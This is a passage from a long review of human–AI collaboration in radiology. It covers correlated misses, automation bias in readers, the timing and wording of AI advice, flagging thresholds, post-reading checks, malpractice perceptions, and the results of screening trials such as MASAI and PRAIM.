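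Multiplying the two separate miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate how many cancers the pair would miss. If the AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist reading alone misses 20%, the product is 2%, or one cancer in 50. This leaves out cancers that the AI flags but the radiologist dismisses, so it could be right only if every AI flag led to further tests whatever the radiologist thought. It also assumes that the radiologist misses 20% of the cancers the AI missed, the same share as for any other cancers. That assumption is wrong if both find the same cancers hard, or if the radiologist has seen the AI's answer.

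### Cancers that are hard for both

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* treats independence between human and AI judgments as an idealised case in which neither sees the other's output. But keeping the readings separate is not enough to make them independent, as figures from South Korea show. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares an AI system with radiologists' original mammogram readings for 454 breast cancer survivors who had developed cancer in the other breast.

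| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The radiologists missed 24% of the cancers the AI found and 79% of those it missed. The radiologists and the AI missed 145 of the same cancers, when about 85 would be expected if their errors were independent.

Many of these cancers were found by ultrasound, MRI or other examinations, so some may have been invisible on the mammogram. If about 133 of the 145 were invisible, the remaining figures would be consistent with radiologists and AI missing visible cancers independently. The high overlap therefore doesn't show that radiologists and AI make the same mistakes on visible cancers. Even so, a hospital that multiplied the two miss rates would greatly underestimate how many cancers a mammogram reading would miss.

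Human and AI errors also differ in some ways. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had missed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by the human readers. Because the researchers chose only cases of disagreement, their results cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

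Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment, since two pumps on the same power supply can fail together. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues applied statistical methods inspired by reliability engineering to radiologists using older detection software in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*. To estimate how often a radiologist and the software fail as a pair, researchers need to know what the radiologist does on the cases where the software is wrong.

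### Sixty cancers, with and without AI

In the invented screening example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI flags 54 of those 60. Suppose a radiologist reads all 10,000 mammograms. For the six cancers the AI misses, the example uses the median sensitivity of Taib's ten readers on cancers the software had missed, which was 71% without AI and 39% with it. For the other 54, it assumes that seeing the AI's marks raises the radiologist's detection rate from 80% to 90%.

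| | Radiologist without AI | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 54 cancers the AI flags | 43.2 | 48.6 |
| Found among the 6 cancers the AI misses | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Total found | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Total missed | 12.5 | 9.1 |

With the AI's help, the radiologist finds about 3.5 more cancers in total, but catches only 2.3 of the six that the AI misses, instead of 4.3.

Under the formula, the chance of missing a cancer with AI is 0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.10, or about 15%. Most of that comes from the second product, which represents cancers the AI flags but the radiologist dismisses (5.4 of 54). With the AI's help, the radiologist finds three fewer cancers than the AI flags on its own.

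The radiologist is still useful, because the AI also flags 946 healthy women. If the radiologist correctly dismissed nine in ten of those flags, about 850 women would avoid unnecessary tests, although the radiologist would also raise some false alarms among the women the AI cleared. In this example, human review helps mainly by reducing false alarms, while hospitals usually justify it as a way to catch the AI's misses.

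A second human reader might restore some of the lost detection. Two readers who each caught 39% of the AI's misses would together catch 63% if their errors were independent, but fewer if the same unmarked image misled both. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, defines a "dependence penalty" to measure this kind of loss. It is the accuracy three readers deciding by majority would have if their errors were independent, minus their actual accuracy.

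### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain for flagged cancers. The radiologist finds about 1.9 fewer of the cancers the AI misses, so detection of the 54 flagged cancers has to rise by at least 3.6 percentage points to offset this. The table shows the result with one or two assumptions changed at a time.

| Assumption | Total found, without AI → with AI | AI misses caught, without AI → with AI |
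|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 47.5 → 50.9 | 4.3 → 2.3 |
| AI raises detection of flagged cancers only to 83% | 47.5 → 47.2 | 4.3 → 2.3 |
| AI lowers detection of its misses only to 59% | 47.5 → 52.1 | 4.3 → 3.5 |
| AI's misses are harder for people too (40% without AI, 22% with it) | 45.6 → 49.9 | 2.4 → 1.3 |
| Fatigue lowers every rate by 5 points | 44.5 → 47.9 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
| Tired readers also rely more on the AI (89% of flagged cancers, 24% of AI misses) | 44.5 → 49.5 | 4.0 → 1.4 |

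The 59% figure is consistent with much of the drop among Taib's readers coming from a stricter threshold for all cases rather than from the missing marks. The five-point fatigue penalty is close to the four-point fall among residents in Krupinski's chest CT experiment.

If tired readers also rely more on the AI, it adds about five detections instead of 3.5, but they catch only 1.4 of the six findings it misses.

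No published study appears to have measured all these quantities in the same readers. Readers might also catch fewer than 39% of the AI's misses in ordinary screening, because cancer is so rare among the cases the AI clears. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without older detection software. They warn that common assessment methods may miss cases where software makes decisions worse.

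*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit the errors of clinicians and AI on the same cases, and notes that current reporting standards do not seem to require this. Such an audit would be slow in breast screening. To estimate the share of AI misses that radiologists catch to within about 15 percentage points, a hospital would need roughly 43 of those misses. At six misses per 10,000 women, it would have to screen about 70,000 and then wait to learn which of them had cancer. The hospital might also have to start again after each software update.

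### 227 radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how radiologists combine AI advice with their own judgment, described in their working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025). They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely, and used chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford.

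The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI's predictions gave a probability for each possible finding. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

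Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. A group of 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without AI and then with it. These repeated readings let Agarwal and colleagues see how the AI changed an individual radiologist's opinion of an X-ray.

Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The two broad categories in the main analysis were airspace opacity (abnormal white areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

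The AI had a higher AUC (0.85) than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates were no closer to the reference answers. They also took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance from the reference answers by 4.0%.

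The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also helped when they had been unsure, but made their readings worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's prediction

More information should not make a radiologist less accurate on average if the radiologist uses it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

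**log odds after seeing the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds before seeing it**

Here the likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the AI's prediction, not in the image. If a radiologist weighs everything correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio counts only the evidence that the AI adds to the radiologist's own.

In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI provides new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. The correct probability is 67%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake automation neglect.

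The other mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. For example, in a group where 10% of patients have a finding, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is a real finding, the radiologist should lower the estimate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would instead raise it to about 59%, because 30% is well above the 10% average.

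Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain the losses. A radiologist who made only that mistake would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap, however, can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. According to the model, this happened in 21.5% of assessments, and the AI did make radiologists less accurate in those cases. Larger gains in about a quarter of assessments almost exactly offset the losses elsewhere, which is why the AI had no average effect.

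The explanation is less certain than the average result, because Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. It is consistent with the evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Even a small weight can push a doubtful finding below the threshold for reporting.

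### AI or radiologist, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to calculate who should decide each case. They assumed a human reading cost $10, and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm did half as much harm as a miss.

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would often do best with the AI's help. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the best policy for airspace opacity left almost all cases to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a miss cost far more, radiologists would decide roughly half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

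Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's four investigators, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for dividing work between AI and humans in this way, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Rajpurkar says current evidence supports neither full automation nor fully integrated assistance.

The result may not apply to hospitals, because the radiologists read old cases remotely and no patient could be harmed. However, many radiologists already work remotely, and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the X-rays. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference.

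Limited training is a stronger objection. The participants received written instructions and a video, saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used some radiology AI before, but they didn't work with this tool for long, so they had little chance to learn when it was reliable. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that better training could change the best policy, because it would assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI if they used the AI's predictions correctly.

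The experiment also covered only chest X-rays and used an algorithm published in 2019. Its finding of no average benefit from AI assistance does not hold in every setting. AI assistance improved average accuracy in the prostate MRI study described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* and in Gommers and colleagues' mammography experiment. The software in the mammography experiment scored particular regions of the image, which may be easier to check than a single probability for a whole X-ray.

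### When a human check is worth the time

A later paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), gives a simpler rule for choosing between a person and automation. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the answer it rates more likely is correct 95% of the time when its probability is 95%, and 60% of the time when its probability is 60%. A person who sees the AI's prediction should decide only the cases where they would be correct more often than the AI.

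The researchers tested the rule with people who classified statements as true or false. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated those cases and gave the uncertain ones to people, but showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing to accuracy. In a second experiment, the accuracy of each of the five policies tested was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted. Their model also suggested that with a newer AI, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

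Fact-checking is much easier to score than radiology, and this form of the rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital would have to weigh them separately. In the screening example, reading the 9,000 cleared mammograms at $10 each would cost $90,000. Before counting the cost of false alarms, that is about $21,000 per additional cancer found if radiologists catch 71% of the cancers the AI missed, or $38,000 if they catch 39%.

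In *When AI Is Not Enough*, Cai and Zychlinski (2025) consider which cases radiologists should read first when they review them all. Their mathematical model has one queue for cases the AI labels positive and another for those it labels negative. It sets priorities using the AI's sensitivity and specificity and how serious false alarms and misses are. They also add limits on waiting times, because a patient whose disease the AI missed could otherwise wait too long in the negative queue.

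*When AI Is Not Enough* also includes an anchoring effect, in which the AI's first answer makes radiologists spend longer on the cases it got wrong. This can change which queue should come first. The paper's calculations favour the model's schedule over a common alternative, but they are not results from a hospital trial. Results from Taib's readers suggest that the AI's answer can also make radiologists miss findings they would otherwise have caught, so a schedule that allowed only for the extra time would overestimate how many of the AI's misses they would catch.

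## When the AI's opinion is shown, and in what form

Hospitals using the same AI software can choose when the radiologist sees its output, how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it, and how the software words its advice. Each choice can change how many abnormalities the radiologist misses.

### Marks before or after the first opinion

A radiologist working alone can use AI marks in three main ways:

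| Arrangement | What the radiologist does | If the AI misses an abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from the start | Opens the image with the marks on it, searches and decides | The missing mark may discourage a full search or make a finding seem harmless |
| Marks on request | Searches, decides, and then chooses whether to see the marks | The first decision stands unless the radiologist asks for the marks and changes it |
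| Marks after a first opinion | Searches, records an opinion, sees the marks, and confirms or changes the opinion | The first opinion stands unless the radiologist withdraws it |

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, which he considers the easiest way to avoid being swayed by it. The opposing argument is that people search less carefully when they expect help later. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues. Readers who expected to see the software's marks afterwards covered less of the image in their first search than readers who had no software.

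Kunar compared the arrangements in two experiments at the University of Warwick. Each had 20 participants, with an average age of 19 and no training in reading mammograms. After a short lesson, they judged 1,000 images under each arrangement. Kunar had digitally added a cancer to 100 of each 1,000. The simulated software put a box around 60 of these cancers, put it in the wrong place for 20 and showed no box for the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the normal images.

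| Experiment | Arrangement | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks from the start | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | Marks on request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | Marks from the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | Marks after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

When the marks were optional, participants asked for them on only 34% of images. They asked about as often on images without cancer as on images with it, so they seem to have been poor at judging when they needed help. Radiologists may also avoid optional marks. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, one radiologist said they would stop using AI if it took too many clicks.

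Searching before seeing the software's boxes reduced misses overall, mainly on images with a box in the wrong place. When the software left a cancer completely unmarked, searching first made no significant difference. When the box was correct, participants who searched first missed more cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

The best order may therefore depend on how good the software is. The overall miss rates imply that searching first prevented at most about 28 misses per 100 cancers that the software had not correctly marked. It caused five additional misses per 100 correctly marked cancers. If the software correctly marked 90 out of 100 cancers, searching first would prevent at most about three misses and cause four or five.

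These numbers are unlikely to carry over to radiologists. Participants spent an average of 1.3 seconds on their first answer and half a second on their second, while Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram without marks. A radiologist would probably look at a mark for longer before dismissing it. Participants who searched first also saw every image twice, and a second look might have helped even without marks. Kunar argues that experts and novices search in fundamentally similar ways, which makes the direction of the effects more credible than their size.

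Studies of nodules on chest CT suggest a smaller benefit for radiologists from seeing the AI's output after their first reading. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review, found two studies that directly compared this order with showing the output from the start. Sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when the output came after the first reading. Across the review, reading time fell when the output was shown from the start and rose when it was shown afterwards. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, describes a similar trade-off but notes that the results vary.

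The AI can also change a radiologist's correct opinion even when the radiologist reads the images first. In Pesapane's own experiment, radiologists without heatmaps abandoned a correct first answer in about a third of readings after seeing an altered recommendation.

### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"

Software can show a message beside the image instead of marking it. This leaves the breast tissue uncovered and does not draw the eye to one spot. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested four sets of messages on 152 non-experts, split into one group per set. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer, and the software was correct on about two-thirds of the images.

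Two groups saw a message only on suspicious images. It read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The remaining two groups saw a message on every image, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" for one group and "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" for the other. The group that saw only "Cancer Present" missed the fewest cancers, and false alarms did not differ significantly between groups.

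Participants relied more on the software when it showed a message for every image, so an explicit all-clear may discourage searching more than the absence of a warning does. This matters for products that label examinations as normal or give every examination a score.

The advantage of "Present" over "Likely" is less certain. The group that saw only "Cancer Likely" missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it did not, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. If this happened by chance, it made the "Cancer Present" group look better by comparison. The firmer wording also widened the gap between misses on flagged and unflagged cancers. Every group had some form of AI advice, so the experiments cannot show whether any message was better than none. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the best-performing version with medical readers.

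Adding detail to the AI's advice can also reduce accuracy. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, 81% of the optometrists' answers were correct without AI, 75% with an AI diagnosis, and 68% with both a diagnosis and an overlay on the image. The AI's output was ambiguous in these cases, so the results do not describe ordinary use, but they suggest that an overlay can make doubtful advice more persuasive.

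### How many marks to show

With a lower threshold, the AI misses fewer cancers but makes more false marks, which take time to check. The table compares three thresholds in the invented screening example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. As before, the radiologist finds 90% of the cancers the AI flags and 39% of those it misses. The middle row repeats the earlier figures, and the other two are also invented.

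| Threshold | Examinations flagged | Cancers the AI misses | False flags per cancer flagged | Cancers the radiologist finds | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 12 | 7 | 47.9 | 1 hour |
| Middle | 1,000 | 6 | 18 | 50.9 | 2.5 hours |
| Low | 3,000 | 2 | 51 | 53.0 | 7.5 hours |

The extra time is calculated at nine seconds per flagged examination. Nine seconds is the difference between the median times Taib's readers took on cases with four or more marks and on cases with none, so it is probably too high for an examination with one mark.

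Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents four AI misses, but the radiologist finds only about two more cancers, because they would have found some of the four without a mark and may dismiss others even with one. The change also adds about 2,000 false flags. If these made the radiologist less attentive to marks, so that detection of flagged cancers fell from 90% to 86%, the total number of cancers found would be 50.7, slightly lower than at the middle threshold.

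Radiologists also differ in how readily they flag an image. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, suggests matching the software's threshold for flagging images to the reader. A reader who flags few images might benefit from more sensitive software, while a stricter setting might be better where false alarms are the main concern. The study did not test this.

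### Checking for misses after the reading

Software can also point out possible misses after the radiologist has finished. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for chest X-rays, called RADAR (Radiologist-AI Diagnostic Assistance and Review). The radiologist first draws a box around each abnormality. A detection model draws its own boxes, and RADAR discards any that overlap with the radiologist's. It shows the remaining boxes as places to look again, without naming a disease, and the radiologist accepts or rejects each one.

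Vutukuri and colleagues had no public collection of real misses for testing RADAR, so they simulated misses by deleting one annotated finding from each of about 30% of the abnormal X-rays. RADAR pointed to 204 of the 263 deleted findings, a recall (sensitivity) of 0.78. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that were correct, was 0.44, which implies about 260 false suggestions.

Vutukuri and colleagues also tried a filter that screened out normal-looking X-rays before RADAR analysed them. Precision rose to 0.48, but recall fell to 0.69. According to these figures, the filter prevented about 60 false suggestions but caused RADAR to miss about 23 more real findings. The team left it out of the final system because they considered missed findings more serious.

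The test probably makes RADAR look better than it would in a hospital. The findings were deleted at random, so many would have been obvious, while the findings radiologists miss in practice tend to be subtle. Vutukuri and colleagues did not test how radiologists respond to the suggestions. They argue that moderate precision discourages blind trust in AI, but frequent false suggestions could teach radiologists to dismiss the correct ones.

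Real misses are also much rarer than simulated ones. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had signed the reports. The software compared its findings with the text of each report and flagged 5,289 examinations (21.1%). A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed these and sent 47 back to the hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses.

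The software therefore flagged about 150 examinations for each confirmed miss. RADAR's researchers had deleted a finding from about one in seven of its test X-rays, while Topff and colleagues confirmed a miss in about one in 700. At the lower rate, if everything else stayed the same, RADAR would raise more than 100 false suggestions for each real miss it found.

The company's radiologist reviewed all the flags in less than five hours, or about three seconds per flag and roughly eight minutes per confirmed miss. However, rejecting 99% of flags at that speed is the kind of task in which people overlook rare findings, so the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses.

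A narrower check raises fewer false alarms. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, describe a system for urgent CT scans that raises an alert only if the AI result is positive, the radiologist's report is negative and the radiologist has not opened the AI's output. Of 12,412 scans with a positive AI result, 46 met these conditions, and 26 of those contained a real finding. The check works best when the radiologist overlooked the AI's warning. It raises no alert if the radiologist saw the warning and wrongly dismissed it.

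The teleradiology company vRad also runs its AI after the radiologist signs the report, to avoid biasing the first reading, according to Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* If the report and the AI disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and can return it to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. None of these checks can find an abnormality that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

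### Showing when the AI is unsure

Software could instead indicate when radiologists should ignore it. Hall describes a mammography system that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The system divides AI readings into three zones. Positive readings are reliable in one zone and negative readings in another. In the third, uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists use their own judgment.

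The idea fits the results of Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists became less accurate when the AI gave a mid-range probability. Hall reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the three zones (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Negative results were correct 94.6% of the time with the zones, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI.

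These gains look too large to expect in ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of negative results were correct without AI, which implies that roughly half the cases had cancer. In a screening programme where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, more than 99% of negative results would be correct even at a sensitivity of 61.7%. Specificity and AUC did not change significantly, so the readers may mainly have lowered their threshold for flagging a case. Bahl calls for larger studies with readers and a wider range of screening populations.

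The zone for reliable negative readings resembles the "Cancer Absent" message in Patterson and Kunar's experiments, so it may carry the same risk.

### Testing reviewers with known cancers

A hospital could test whether radiologists still catch cancers that the AI misses by adding known examples to the reading list under invented names. Evans and colleagues inserted known cancers this way and found a 30% miss rate, which the hospital could not have calculated from its ordinary records at the time. Their experiment did not involve AI advice, and it did not test whether the insertions made radiologists more careful.

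With inserted cases, a hospital would not have to screen about 70,000 women to collect the roughly 43 AI misses it needs for an audit. At 25 seconds each, reading 43 inserted mammograms would take only 18 minutes. If the hospital also wanted to know whether AI advice was causing misses, it could show some cancers with the AI's output and others without it. With about 37 cancers in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Taib's experiment (71% versus 39%). Measuring each radiologist separately would require that many cases per radiologist.

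Finding suitable cases would be harder. In the invented example, the AI misses six cancers per 10,000 women, so hospitals would probably have to share a collection. They would also have to test each software update on it, because a new version might find some of the cancers that the old one missed.

The insertions have other drawbacks. Staff must remove the invented patients before appointment letters go out, and the radiologists must agree to take part. Adding 43 cancers to 10,000 examinations would raise prevalence from 0.6% to 1.0%, which could slightly change how the radiologists read. In emergency work, every inserted scan would delay a real patient, and a scan with no earlier images or hospital record might be easy to recognise. An occasional test in breast screening therefore looks more practical than a continuous one in an emergency department.

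### What mock jurors blame a radiologist for

Radiologists also have to consider how their use of AI would look in court. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults considered a case online in which a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke had a CT scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

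In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and again after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Among participants who considered the single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those who considered the double reading. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). AJMC's introduction reverses the result, but its counts are clear.

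Carey compares these results with 56.3% for a radiologist who did not use AI. Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants only to the two versions with AI, so this figure probably comes from their earlier research. The comparison suggests that reading twice removes most of the extra blame for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes that earlier study, in which participants considered similar cases under five conditions, one without AI and four with it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they were more likely to blame a radiologist for a miss if the AI had found the abnormality. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect, perhaps because a radiologist who dismisses a flag looks less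 careless if jurors know that many flags are false. AJMC adds that participants were less likely to blame a radiologist for a miss if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

Together, these results suggest that radiologists have a legal reason to agree with AI. If they dismiss a correct flag, they may face more blame than they would have without the software. If they accept a false one, the patient may have unnecessary tests but is less likely to sue. If they and the AI both miss a cancer, the AI's answer may help excuse the error, although patients most need an independent reading in these cases.

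According to Parikh and Lexa, some hospitals strengthen this incentive by keeping the AI's marks permanently in the image archive, so anyone reviewing the case later can see that a radiologist rejected a mark. In a survey they cite, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

The mock-jury results may not predict real verdicts. Participants read a short description and did not hear opposing lawyers, and Carey notes that most radiology malpractice claims never reach trial. The 2026 study also tested only a case in which the AI was right, so it cannot show whether reading twice protects a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality. Bernstein and colleagues expect a first reading without AI to reduce automation bias, but the study did not measure accuracy, and in its scenario the second reading changed how jurors judged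 the radiologist but not the patient's outcome.

At 25 seconds each, reading 10,000 mammograms a second time would also add 69 hours of work. If radiologists looked again only at the 1,000 that the AI flagged, they would need about seven hours. Their first opinion would stand whenever the AI flagged nothing, so a missing mark could not persuade them to withdraw a finding.

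## AI as second reader, filter or final check: results in practice

American clinics adopted detection software for mammograms long before anyone knew whether it helped. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use, and within about ten years clinics were running it on most of the country's screening mammograms. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and sensitivity did not change significantly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was about 91.5% either way.

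Deep-learning software is more accurate, and researchers have now tested it in whole screening services. The three main studies divided the reading between people and AI differently.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 105,934 | 463,094 | 55,581 |
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational; radiologists chose when to use AI | Two radiologists and the AI read every mammogram |
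| Role of the AI | Decides between one reader and two, and marks suspicious spots | Tags normal examinations, and alerts a reader who calls a suspicious one normal | Separate reader |
| Human check when the AI finds nothing | One radiologist, who sees the low score | Two radiologists, one or both of whom see the "normal" tag | One radiologist, who does not see the AI's result, if the AI replaces the other |

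### One reader or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which radiologists were supposed to do only at the end of a reading.

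However, the radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted this to create a "beneficial bias", in which readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The drawback is that when a mammogram with cancer scores 7 or less, only one radiologist reads it, with no AI marks and a reassuringly low score.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
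|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) in 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. They kept false alarms down by often overruling the software. The software rated 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%.

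The benefit may have grown during the trial. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those cancers from the final totals leaves about 94 detected with AI and 58 without among the remaining women, a difference of roughly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more, but chance could also explain a change of this size.

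Sixteen radiologists did all the reading, 14 of them with more than five years' experience. Hernström and colleagues do not report how tired the readers were or how many cancers they found among low-scoring mammograms. The results therefore show that the whole arrangement works, but not how much it depends on a radiologist catching what the AI misses. Lång's planned analysis of the control group could help answer that.

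### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew too fast for any reader to have found them. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so MASAI used them as its main outcome.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. They designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and it passed that test narrowly. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result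 as fewer missed cancers. In descriptive comparisons of small numbers, the AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59).

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. How much the women benefited depends on what would have happened if these additional cancers had been missed. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The number of low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not rise.

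### An alert after a normal reading

PRAIM was a study of AI in Germany's national screening programme, which uses double reading and sends any mammogram that either reader finds suspicious to a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes two functions of the software, made by the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these normal, an alert showed the location of the suspicious spot, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

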